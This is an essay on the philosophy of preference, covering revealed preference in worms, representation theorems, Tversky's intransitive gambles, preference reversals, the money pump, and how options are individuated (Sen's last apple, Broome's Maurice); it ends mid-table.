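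Katzen and colleagues also recorded activity in AWC, a neuron that responds to food odours and can cut a swing of the head short. It reacted strongly when good food gave way to worse food, and more strongly in experienced worms. But its activity did not track the utility of what the worms chose or how strongly they favoured *Comamonas*, and it was highest near the point where the two foods were equally dense. Other neurons might encode value, but the researchers' proposed model does not require this. In the model, some neurons shorten the swings and others lengthen them, so the head spends more time on the side with better food.

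The worm has some of the connections that were missing in the man whom a hypnotist had conditioned to drink from blue vials. Worms learn which food is better, and this learning depends on dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in many animals. In a T-shaped maze with one food at the end of each arm, more worms gathered at the *Comamonas*, even when the experimenters had laced both patches with a poison that paralyses worms on arrival. So a worm doesn't have to try both foods before it favours one. In other experiments cited by Katzen and colleagues, pairing the less favoured food with cocaine or methamphetamine reversed the worms' choice. All of this would count towards a preference even in a worm that sometimes violated GARP.

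It is harder to find anything in the worm that works like a belief. Romeo would put the poison down if someone told him that Juliet was asleep, although he would still want the same things. In the worm, one smell seems both to indicate where the food is and to draw the head towards it, so there may be no way to change what the worm takes to be true without also changing what attracts it. Katzen and colleagues make the related point that passing GARP "neither presupposes nor establishes" reasoning. The worm has a choice-disposition, and if the state its learning leaves behind is mental, it also has a broad preference for *Comamonas*. Many people would hesitate to say that it *wants* one food more than the other, and testing it on more budget lines would not help them decide.

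### What "as if" leaves open

Afriat's theorem is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences or choices which meet certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Other representation theorems show that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

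A theorem like this proves that at least one such description exists, but there may be many. Suppose another shopper buys two apples and six oranges on Monday, and six apples and two oranges on Tuesday. She spends £10 each day and could not have afforded the other basket, which would have cost £14. Some utility functions that fit her purchases rank Monday's basket higher, and others rank Tuesday's higher. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that, in general, if purchases do not reveal that one bundle is at least as good as another, some complete and transitive preference that fits them ranks the second strictly higher. The shopper's purchases satisfy GARP whether she prefers one of the baskets or has never compared them.

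More data would help with the baskets, but the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that a similar problem remains even if we know all of a person's preferences between gambles. If we can describe an agent as having probabilities p and maximising expected utility, we can also describe her as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are not probabilities, because her degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation add up to 11, while certainty is only 10. To get the same preferences, we say that she follows a different rule, subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility.

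Suppose Romeo is 75 per cent sure that Juliet is dead. A life with her is worth 10 to him, a life without her 0, and his own death 2. On the usual description, waiting is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and poison is worth 2, so he waits. On the alternative description, he believes that she is dead to degree 7.75 and that she is alive to degree 3.25, and 1 is subtracted from each degree before it is multiplied by the worth of the outcome. Waiting then scores 2.25 × 10 = 22.5 and poison scores (2.25 + 6.75) × 2 = 18. Every score is nine times the old one, so Romeo makes the same choice in every situation under either description.

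The two descriptions may attribute the same beliefs to Romeo on different scales, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperature. If so, it is only a convention that his beliefs obey the laws of probability, and we learn nothing about his mind from the theorem. If the descriptions attribute different states to him, we can't tell from his preferences which one he is in.

Some philosophers use representation theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and others use them to justify the rules that people should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can do neither. They attack, among others, the assumption that the probabilities in the representation match the person's actual degrees of belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision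 Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't guarantee this.

A defender could reply that having certain utilities just *is* being disposed to choose in a way that fits them, so there is no further state for the description to match. But then the worm that can't taste, the man buying birdseed for his neighbour and a woman who really values two goods equally all have the same utilities, even though they would react differently to news, a new instruction or a better smell, as Dora and Emma did to their course in statistics. The defender could reasonably require the description to cover those reactions too, but they are the collateral connections again and go well beyond the axioms.

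An economist who only wants to predict the demand for birdseed can ignore why people buy it. *How not to do decision theory* (Dekel and Lipman, 2010) includes prediction among the goals of economic theory. But the theorems about gambles can't explain what makes a preference genuine, because they assume that an agent has preferences and show how to assign numbers to them. Afriat's theorem starts from purchases instead, but purchases can satisfy GARP whether they result from liking, obedience or the swing of a worm's head.

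## Gamblers with intransitive choices: preferences that break the axioms

The man who splits his neighbour's money between cat food and birdseed satisfies the coherence axioms without caring how much of each he buys. So satisfying the axioms is not enough for ordinary preference, but it could still be necessary. If it were, an agent who broke them would have no genuine preferences, however firmly she chose.

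Completeness is the easiest axiom to give up. A woman who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda may still prefer soup to salad, and the gap in her preferences doesn't weaken that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps by how they could close. If she hasn't tasted one of two cheeses, trying it may show her which she likes better, and the gap can close in only one way. If she is comparing two careers she knows little about, she might come to prefer either, and nothing about her so far settles which. Some gaps never close because she can't weigh the options against each other, as with the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances. Many gaps are also harmless, since someone who likes one of five dishes best can order it without ranking the other four.

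Full transitivity is nearly as hard to insist on, because the axiom covers indifference as well as strict preference. The encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a man who likes his coffee unsweetened is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, he would be indifferent between the first cup and the last. But he clearly prefers the first, and the intransitivity of his indifference is no good reason to deny that he has this preference.

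A more plausible requirement is that nobody can strictly prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Psychologists have tried to find people with such preferences.

### Five gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles on purpose. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
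| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 25 cents was easy to see but a difference of 1/24 in the chance was not. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large. He called this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. Someone who follows it takes a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, and then takes e over a.

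Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbours in the table but chose e over a. The eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

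The majority choices of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 80 per cent, c over d 95 per cent and d over e every time, but chose e over a 75 per cent of the time. Another explained that he picked the higher payoff when the gambles were similar and the higher probability when they were very different. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Most of the students thought people's preferences are transitive and should be.

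Tversky thought that similar cycles occur outside the laboratory. A man wants the simplest version of a car, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering for another $78, which seems negligible at that price, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. The man accepts these and other extras for the same reason, until the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car to this one, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

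### Changing rankings or real cycles?

A woman whose ranking of three gambles changes with her mood can choose A over B more than half the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most reports of intransitive preferences overlook this possibility. In their *mixture model*, a person's ranking varies in this way, but each ranking allows at most two of those three choices, so the probabilities of the three can't add up to more than 2.

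People can violate this condition even when their majority choices form a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic choosing where to meet his student. He chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. If he had a ranking every time he chose, he could rank the library above the alumni centre at most 10 per cent of the time, and the coffee shop above the library at most 10 per cent. He would therefore choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time, rather than 70.

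Six of Tversky's eight students broke the condition too. For the student who always took d over e, the probabilities for a, d and e add up to 0.60 + 1.00 + 0.75 = 2.35. But each student chose only 20 times per pair, so a person whose true probabilities obey the condition will sometimes break it by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for this, only the choices of the student who always took d over e were significantly inconsistent with changing rankings. Since Tversky had picked the eight for their apparent intransitivity, one such result is weak evidence. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985, though few later writers noticed, that Tversky's statistical test was wrong and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the correct test.

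Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened. They updated Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles. In one, every gamble had the same average winnings, and in the other the prizes were goods such as 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each person made 818 choices. Out of 54 sets of choices, two broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same person. With a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, chance alone would produce two or three. The test was also reasonably sensitive, detecting about 77 per cent of the violations when the researchers simulated people with randomly chosen probabilities outside the limits.

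Even so, passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. Imagine a woman who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5. She passes easily, although her preferences are cyclic every day. To find this out, an experimenter would have to ask her about all three pairs in one sitting.

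Later research has not settled how common real cycles are. *Risky decision making* (2016) concludes that the older evidence for systematic intransitivity was not decisive, because people with transitive preferences could have produced it by changing their preferences or making mistakes. But Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to invite cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common preference pattern, even when they considered transitive explanations that allowed for noise.

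Their design uses the fact that "more likely to pay more" is not a transitive relation. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: £2, £4 and £9 in the first; £1, £6 and £8 in the second; and £3, £5 and £7 in the third. If someone plays the first two together, there are nine equally likely results, and the first lottery pays more in five of them. The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, by the same margin. A person who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, with the same good reason each time.

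A cycle can also arise when someone considers every feature of the options. Tversky considered people who compare options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more features, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if the advantage is proportional to the difference. Suppose a woman looking for a flat scores three of them for size, light and quiet. The first gets 2, 1 and 0, the second 0, 2 and 1, and the third 1, 0 and 2. She compares all three scores each time, counting a difference of 1 as an advantage of 1, but a difference of 2 is so noticeable that she counts it as 4. The first flat then beats the second, because it gains 4 on size and loses only 1 on light and 1 on quiet. The second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first by the same margin.

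### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People also contradict themselves when experimenters ask about the same two bets in different ways, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. In a typical pair from the later literature, the safe bet wins $4 with 35 chances in 36 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot wins $16 with 11 chances in 36 and otherwise loses $1.50. The safe bet pays $3.86 on average and the long shot $3.85.

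Lichtenstein and Slovic first asked people to choose between the bets in each pair, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Economists had reason to doubt the result, since the students in that experiment had no money at stake, and people naming a selling price may ask for more than they would accept, as they do when haggling. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested these and other objections, hoping to show that the effect did not matter for economics. But the reversals persisted when people played for real money and had an incentive to name honest prices. Grether and Plott concluded that people may not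 be optimising anything, even in such simple choices.

A preference reversal looks like a cycle. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $5. She presumably finds each bet exactly as good as its price, and she prefers $5 to $4, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot. This argument assumes that her prices measure the same preference as her choices. Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that a reversal seems to imply either that her preferences are intransitive or that they violate *procedure invariance*, the assumption that different ways of asking about a preference give the same answer.

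Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of money between the prices. With prices of $4 and $5, they could ask the same person to choose between each bet and $4.50 for certain. Her answers indicate what went wrong:

| Long shot or $4.50? | Safe bet or $4.50? | Cause of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4.50 | Her choices are intransitive |
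| $4.50 | $4.50 | She priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She priced the safe bet too low |
| $4.50 | Safe bet | She made both pricing errors |

Only about a tenth of the reversals fitted the first row, and about two-thirds fitted the second. So most of the people who reversed had priced the long shot above the sum for which they would actually give it up, rather than chosen in a circle. Tversky and colleagues explain this by *scale compatibility*. Because a price is an amount of money, people focus more on the amounts they could win when they set a price than when they choose. The proportions may differ for other reversals. With payments at different dates, there is evidence that intransitive choices contribute substantially, alongside errors in pricing.

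In the course slides *Preference Reversal*, Gray asks whether a person who chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but puts a higher price on the long shot, can have both preferences. She has only one broad preference, for the safe bet, because she would choose it if offered just the two. Naming a price for the long shot is a different act, with different alternatives. It is less clear which bet she *wants* more, because her choice and her prices are conflicting evidence. She may have no settled answer until somebody asks, and her answer may then depend on whether she is asked to choose or to name a price.

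### Is transitivity part of what "prefer" means?

Probably the best reason to think that genuine preferences must be transitive comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia, he compares preference with length and asks what it would mean to measure length with numbers if it were not transitive. Until someone finds an answer, he says, "we must strive to interpret 'longer than' so that it comes out transitive", and he holds that the same is true of "preferred to".

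On Davidson's view, someone who finds circular preferences should react as a carpenter would to circular measurements of length. Suppose she measured three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. She would suspect that she had misread the tape or that one of the rods had expanded in the sun, rather than conclude that length is intransitive. If she kept getting such results with every tape, she would begin to doubt that she was measuring length.

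The mixture model more or less applies this advice. When a person's choices seem circular, researchers can use the model to check whether the choices fit rankings that change but are transitive each time. They usually do, which gives Davidson some support. But the choices of one student in Tversky's experiment and one person in the later experiment did not fit. If transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefer", these two people did not prefer what they chose.

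It is hard to believe that the student who took d over e 20 times out of 20 did not really prefer d. He was choosing for real money, the bigger prize was a good reason to take d, and he presumably wanted d more than e at that moment. Only his choices between other pairs count against this preference.

Davidson could appeal to the word "more". Someone with an ordinary preference for d over e wants d more, and "more" suggests amounts. If the student's desire for a is stronger than his desire for b, and so on down to e, his desire for e can't also be stronger than his desire for a, any more than the third rod can be longer than the first. This is a good argument if each desire has a fixed strength, independent of the comparison.

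But not all comparisons work like that. One tennis player may usually beat a second, who usually beats a third, who usually beats the first, because each player's style works better against some opponents than others. "Usually beats" still has a meaning here, even though we can't give the players numbers such that the one with the higher number usually wins in every pairing. The woman choosing a flat is in a similar position. How much she wants the first flat depends on what she is comparing it with, since its size matters more next to the smallest flat. No utility function represents her preferences, but she can still say which of any two flats she would rather have and why.

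Davidson can also be read as making a weaker claim, that a person can have some intransitive preferences but not too many. This fits his wider view that we can make sense of someone's attitudes only if we find her largely rational. We take Tversky's students to be choosing between gambles because they understood the cards and would rather win $5 than $4 at the same odds. If a student had also preferred losing to winning and changed his mind about which was which, we would wonder whether he was choosing between gambles at all.

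The weaker reading is much more plausible, but it doesn't give the axioms a special role. To interpret the students, we rely on connections between their choices, their beliefs and their aims. Most of these connections would survive a few cycles, and some would survive many. The old man's search for his green blanket is connected to his beliefs and aims in this way, even if he could never rank his other blankets. Broome remarks that our preferences may be very far from satisfying the axioms, and the experiments partly support him. Nearly three-quarters of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students contradicted themselves every time they chose the safe bet, yet nobody doubted that they had preferences about money. If "not too many" allows for people like these students, it excludes only creatures so disordered that we couldn't tell what they were choosing between.

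### The money pump

The axioms could still be norms that people ought to satisfy, even though they can have preferences without doing so. Tversky's students thought of transitivity this way. He also cites evidence from the 1960s that people who notice their own intransitive choices tend to correct them.

The best-known argument for the norm is the money pump. The encyclopedia traces the basic idea to Frank Ramsey, and Davidson helped to work it out in a paper of 1955. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange any stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A, and the dealer makes three offers:

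1. She gives him A and 10 cents for C.
2. She gives him C and 10 cents for B.
3. She gives him B and 10 cents for A.

She now has the stamp she came with and 30 cents less. If her preferences stay the same, the dealer can start again, and after ten rounds she will have paid him $3.

The argument requires her to prefer C with 10 cents gone to A with nothing gone, then B with 20 cents gone to C with 10 cents gone, and so on. According to the encyclopedia, this rests on two assumptions: that she can compare packages of stamps and money, and that however much she has already paid, she would always pay some further sum for the next exchange. Even these assumptions don't imply that she will be ruined. If she pays 10 cents for the first exchange and each later payment is half the one before, the dealer will never get as much as 20 cents in total. But after three exchanges she will have lost 17.5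 cents and be back with the stamp she started with.

A dealer would succeed less often with Tversky's student, whose choices varied. If the student starts with e and makes each choice with the probability observed in the experiment, there is about a 43 per cent chance (1.00 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75) that he will swap e for d, d for c, c for b, b for a and a for e without refusing. This assumes that the choices are independent and that a small fee would not deter him. Someone who tossed a coin each time would complete the round about 3 per cent of the time.

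Preference reversals also allow a money pump, as Gray's slides explain. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. A dealer can sell her the long shot for $5, trade her the safe bet for it, and then buy the safe bet back for $4, leaving her with no bet and a dollar less. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made such trades with real subjects in 1990, and most of them stopped reversing after losing money a few times.

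Broome points out that the pump exploits a person's dispositions to choose, so the argument is only about broad preferences. The dealer needs the collector to hand over the stamp and 10 cents, and it makes no difference to him whether desire, habit or a decision causes her to do it.

Either kind of preference can be circular without the other. One collector may want A more than B, B more than C and C more than A, but keep her money because she has resolved never to pay for an exchange in a stamp shop. Another may want A most, B next and C least, but have decided last month to take C whenever someone offers it for A, because a friend told him that C would rise in value. He no longer believes the friend but hasn't dropped the plan, so the dealer can still pump him for money even though his wants are consistently ranked.

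So the pump gives people a reason to change what they are disposed to do, but no direct reason to want different things. A decision may be enough to change the disposition. This fits Chu and Chu's subjects, who learned to choose and set prices without losing money but may have been just as torn between a likely $4 and an unlikely $16 as before.

Even for dispositions, the argument is weaker outside the stamp shop. Tversky doubted that his students were irrational, because fully comparing complicated options takes effort and people need shortcuts. The students' shortcut of ignoring small differences in the odds cost them at most 12 cents in average winnings on any one choice, while attending to the large difference between a and e saved them 37 cents. Tversky remarked that people who use such methods assume the world is not designed to take advantage of them. He added that he had designed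 his experiment to do so.

### Mandler's dilemma

Decision theorists usually want preferences to be complete and transitive. The economist Michael Mandler argued in *A Difficult Choice in Preference Theory* (2001) that no single notion of preference makes both requirements reasonable. Yasgur sets out the argument in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (2011).

The standard defence of completeness treats preferences as choices. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one at a school in the city and one on a farm, and can't say which she would rather have. If she doesn't answer by Friday, she will lose both and be unemployed, which she would hate, so she will pick one. If picking the farm counts as preferring it, she has a preference after all, and the same argument applies to any two options. But she picked a job only to avoid unemployment, without judging that the farm would be better for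 her.

In the money pump, by contrast, preferences are judgements about the agent's own welfare. The collector's loss of 30 cents matters because it leaves her worse off, and each exchange looked like an improvement to her. If preferences are only choices, it is less clear what is wrong with a cycle.

The job offers show how a harmless cycle can arise. If the school offered a £1,000 bonus, the woman would take the school with the bonus over the school without it. She can't rank either against the farm, so when she has to choose, she might take the school without the bonus over the farm on one occasion and the farm over the school with the bonus on another. Her choices form a cycle, but none of them goes against anything she believes about the jobs. She could lose the £1,000 by swapping the school with the bonus for the farm, and then the farm for the school without it. She can avoid this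 without a complete ranking of the jobs if she remembers what she has already given up and refuses the second swap.

If preferences are judgements instead, transitivity is plausible. Someone who believes that the first of three jobs would be better for her than the second, and the second better than the third, should believe that the first would be better than the third. But then completeness fails, because the woman has no belief about whether the farm would be better for her than the school, and rationality doesn't require her to form one.

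Amartya Sen had earlier found a related tension in Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. Samuelson wanted to do without states of mind, but Sen objected, as Yasgur explains it, that choosing inconsistently is a mistake only if some attitude or judgement lies behind the choices. Yasgur thinks Mandler's dilemma may even understate the problem, since completeness is not a requirement of rationality and the money pump does not justify transitivity. He mentions theorists who drop one of the conditions or keep both as idealisations. He proposes starting from an account of reasons, which he thinks can justify both conditions in limited areas, though with different force.

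Mandler's first reading is close to broad preference, and his second is a belief about which option is better, which is different from wanting one option more than another. But someone who is forced to choose may not have even a broad preference. The woman with the job offers picks the farm on Friday, but she might just as easily have picked the school if the deadline had been Thursday. A broad preference for the farm requires a state that would *typically* cause her to take that job, and she may have no such state.

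## The guest who leaves the last apple: how options are described

Tversky had fixed his students' options, so he could say that their choices were circular. Each gamble was a prize and a chance of winning it, and he assumed that nothing else about it mattered to them. Outside the laboratory, a person's options are often harder to identify, and an observer who describes them badly may find inconsistency in someone who has made no mistake.

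The best-known example comes from Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest can take the last apple from the fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

The guest's possible options are taking nothing (x), taking one particular apple (y) and taking the other apple (z). She chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. This violates the consistency requirement that economists took from Samuelson's early theory, because she chooses y when x is available and x when y is available. It also violates a simpler condition, *contraction consistency*, which says that if someone chooses an option from a set, she should still choose it after some of the other options are removed. The condition seems obviously right. For comparison, if the fastest runner in a race comes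 from Leeds, she is also the fastest of the runners from Leeds.

A person can violate the condition and still be predictable. Suppose a man always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the 80-gram slice when the only other slice is 100 grams. If the host adds a 120-gram slice, he takes the 100-gram slice, which he turned down before.

Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency of choice is confused, because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Unlike sentences, acts can't contradict each other by themselves. Leaving one apple and taking another conflict only if nothing that mattered to the guest changed in between.

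A longer menu can also change what someone believes. In an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak. When the waiter says there are also snails and frog's legs, he switches to steak, because he now trusts the kitchen. Sen's guest is different, since she learns nothing new about the first apple from the presence of the second.

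The guest is a problem for Broome's definition of broad preference. Its clause "a choice between a and b only" removes third options, such as the cake that kept us from learning whether Ana prefers soup to salad. In the guest's case, removing the third option creates the problem. She takes nothing when her only options are an apple or nothing, so the definition implies that she prefers having nothing to having an apple. But she would rather have the apple. She would eat it in her own kitchen, and she would be pleased if the host slipped it into her bag as she left.

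Broome could appeal to the word "typically". Most of the time, when the guest can have an apple or nothing, nobody else is waiting for the apple, and she takes it. That may be enough to show that she prefers the apple, but it doesn't help with a monk who has eaten at a common table all his life and never takes the last of anything. He could long for the apple every evening and still leave it. A better reply is that the guest and the monk are choosing between taking the last apple and leaving it for someone else, not between an apple and nothing, and they prefer to leave it.

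### Splitting an option in two

Politeness can also make choices form a full cycle. Mamou (2018) gives an example, credited to Sen, in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when she offers you the large apple and the small one, you politely take the small one.

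The usual fix is to describe the options more finely, which philosophers call *reindividuation*. "The large apple" covers two options: taking it when your friend gets an orange, and taking it when she is left with the small apple. You rank the first option above the orange, the orange above the small apple, and the small apple above the second option, so your ranking is transitive. Sen's guest likewise ranks taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Thoma used the same method to defend revealed preference, describing Romeo's options as he saw them.

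Here the finer description is the one most guests would give themselves. Unfortunately, the method works just as well when there is nothing to be said for it, as Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows with a general recipe. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Then

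A (not B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (not C),

and the cycle is gone. The recipe uses no information about the options or the person, so if anyone may apply it at any time, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. Contraction consistency becomes empty too. If the description of each option includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, and no two choices can conflict.

Filipović illustrates the danger with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He says he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, or Volkswagen when Renault is. His preferences become transitive if we count buying Fiat over Renault and buying Fiat over Volkswagen as different options, even though a Fiat share pays the same return whichever share he turned down. A stamp collector could relabel her stamps the same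 way, but the money pump would still leave her poorer.

### Maurice chooses a holiday

Broome examined this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) through a traveller called Maurice, who chooses between two options at a time. He chooses a holiday at home over Rome because cities bore him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, which he thinks would be cowardly. Turning down the mountains for Rome seems to him cultured rather than cowardly.

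Maurice can say that staying at home is two options, and that he ranks them like this:

home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not mountaineering).

Four options make six pairs, but Maurice can face only three of them: home or Rome, Rome or mountaineering, and mountaineering or home. Transitivity constrains his preferences over the other three, requiring him, for example, to prefer "home (not Rome)" to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because when mountaineering is available, staying home means turning it down, which is a different option. His *practical* preferences, those between options he could have to choose between, don't form a cycle, so they can't violate transitivity.

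The missing pairs are also a problem for broad preference. Preferences about the weather or the past could still count as broad if we imagined an offer the person believed was genuine. Maurice can't believe in an offer of only "home (not Rome)" or mountaineering, because the description contradicts itself. If he has a preference between the two, it must consist in something other than a disposition to choose.

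Broome limits which differences count. On his principle of individuation, two outcomes are different options only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, it makes staying at home worse, so Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, both ways of staying at home are one option, and his preferences are circular.

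In Broome's second version, Maurice may draw any distinctions he likes but must be indifferent between options that no justifier separates. He ranks "home (not Rome)" three places above "home (not mountaineering)". If rationality requires him to rank them equally, he has to give up part of his ranking, so both versions lead to the same conclusion.

Either way, decision theory has to say that some preferences are irrational by themselves. David Hume denied this, writing that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". A *moderate Humean* accepts any single preference but requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. Broome argues that this position is unstable because the moderate Humean can't require Maurice to be indifferent between two ways of staying at home, which would forbid a preference. But without such requirements,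 her consistency conditions allow every pattern of practical preferences. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean allows any preferences at all.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Mamou replies that Broome expects decision theory to settle how options should be described, which has to be done before the theory is applied. Textbook writers who describe bets on the colour of a ball assume that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If she also liked red for its own sake, they should have included that in the outcomes. Mamou calls this assumption the *relevance claim*. Maurice can't say both that "home" leaves nothing out and that his fear of cowardice matters. The first claim makes his preferences intransitive and therefore irrational, while the second makes them consistent. A moderate Humean can accept either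 verdict without saying which description is right, since that question belongs to a separate theory of representation.

The same question arises when the wording of a choice affects people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the first programme is described as one under which "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble. Mamou points out that these answers are inconsistent only if the subjects regard "being saved" and "not dying" as the same outcome.

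Mamou's division of labour shows that decision theory alone does not refute the moderate Humean. But it only moves Broome's difficulty to the earlier stage, where Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed. If "caring" about a difference means only choosing differently when it is present, Herb cares about which share he turned down, and any behaviour will again pass.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to distinguish Maurice from people like Herb without making rationality depend on Broome's justifiers. As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home *because* of how the two are related. On this test, Maurice's preferences are rational if he says yes and would rank "home (not Rome)" above mountaineering in a thought experiment. They are not rational if he has never noticed the cycle or doesn't care about the relation.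 Tversky's student who doubted that his choices were intransitive would probably fail.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, a traveller who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Italy when she could have stayed in her own country, so she prefers home to Rome. Rome, not home, changes with the alternative, so she has no reason to rank "home (not Rome)" above the mountains, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could test every way of splitting the options, but Mamou thinks this asks people to compare too many impossible pairs.

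Broome's own test is hard to apply, for a different reason. Filipović borrows a worry from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and imagines that Maurice would spend a holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. It is also unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't count if feeling silly does.

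Filipović would rather leave the options as they were and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. One could then require transitive preferences of Herb when he buys shares but not of Maurice when he plans a holiday. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, had already argued that rationality does not necessarily require transitive preferences.

Most of this debate is about whether Maurice is rational, which is a separate question from whether his preferences are genuine. A difference between options can matter to someone even if it doesn't justify a preference. For example, a child who wants milk in a blue cup and would refuse the same milk in a red one genuinely prefers the blue cup.

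### Properties that motivate

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that the properties of people's options drive their choices. A man may want to go to the cinema to see the film, but also want to stay away because going would disappoint his mother. Decision theory treats his evening out as one outcome and takes his attitude to it as given. Pettit concluded that the theory can't stand on its own, because it needs everyday psychology to determine when two outcomes are the same. Mamou accepts that decision theory is incomplete but finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

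Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, turn the idea about properties into a formal model. At any time, some set M of properties *motivates* the agent, and she ignores the rest. She also has a *weighing relation*, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. For any options x and y,

she weakly prefers x to y if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

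The weighing relation stays the same, but M can change, and her preferences change with it. Dietrich and List mention someone who used to choose food for its rich taste but, after suffering from gallstones, considers only whether it is healthy.

Applied to Sen's guest, the model needs two properties, being an apple and being the last one. Suppose her weighing relation puts "apple" above having neither property, and having neither above both "apple and last" and "last" alone. Her preferences then depend on what motivates her:

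| Properties that motivate her | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Apple, last | One of two apples ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple |
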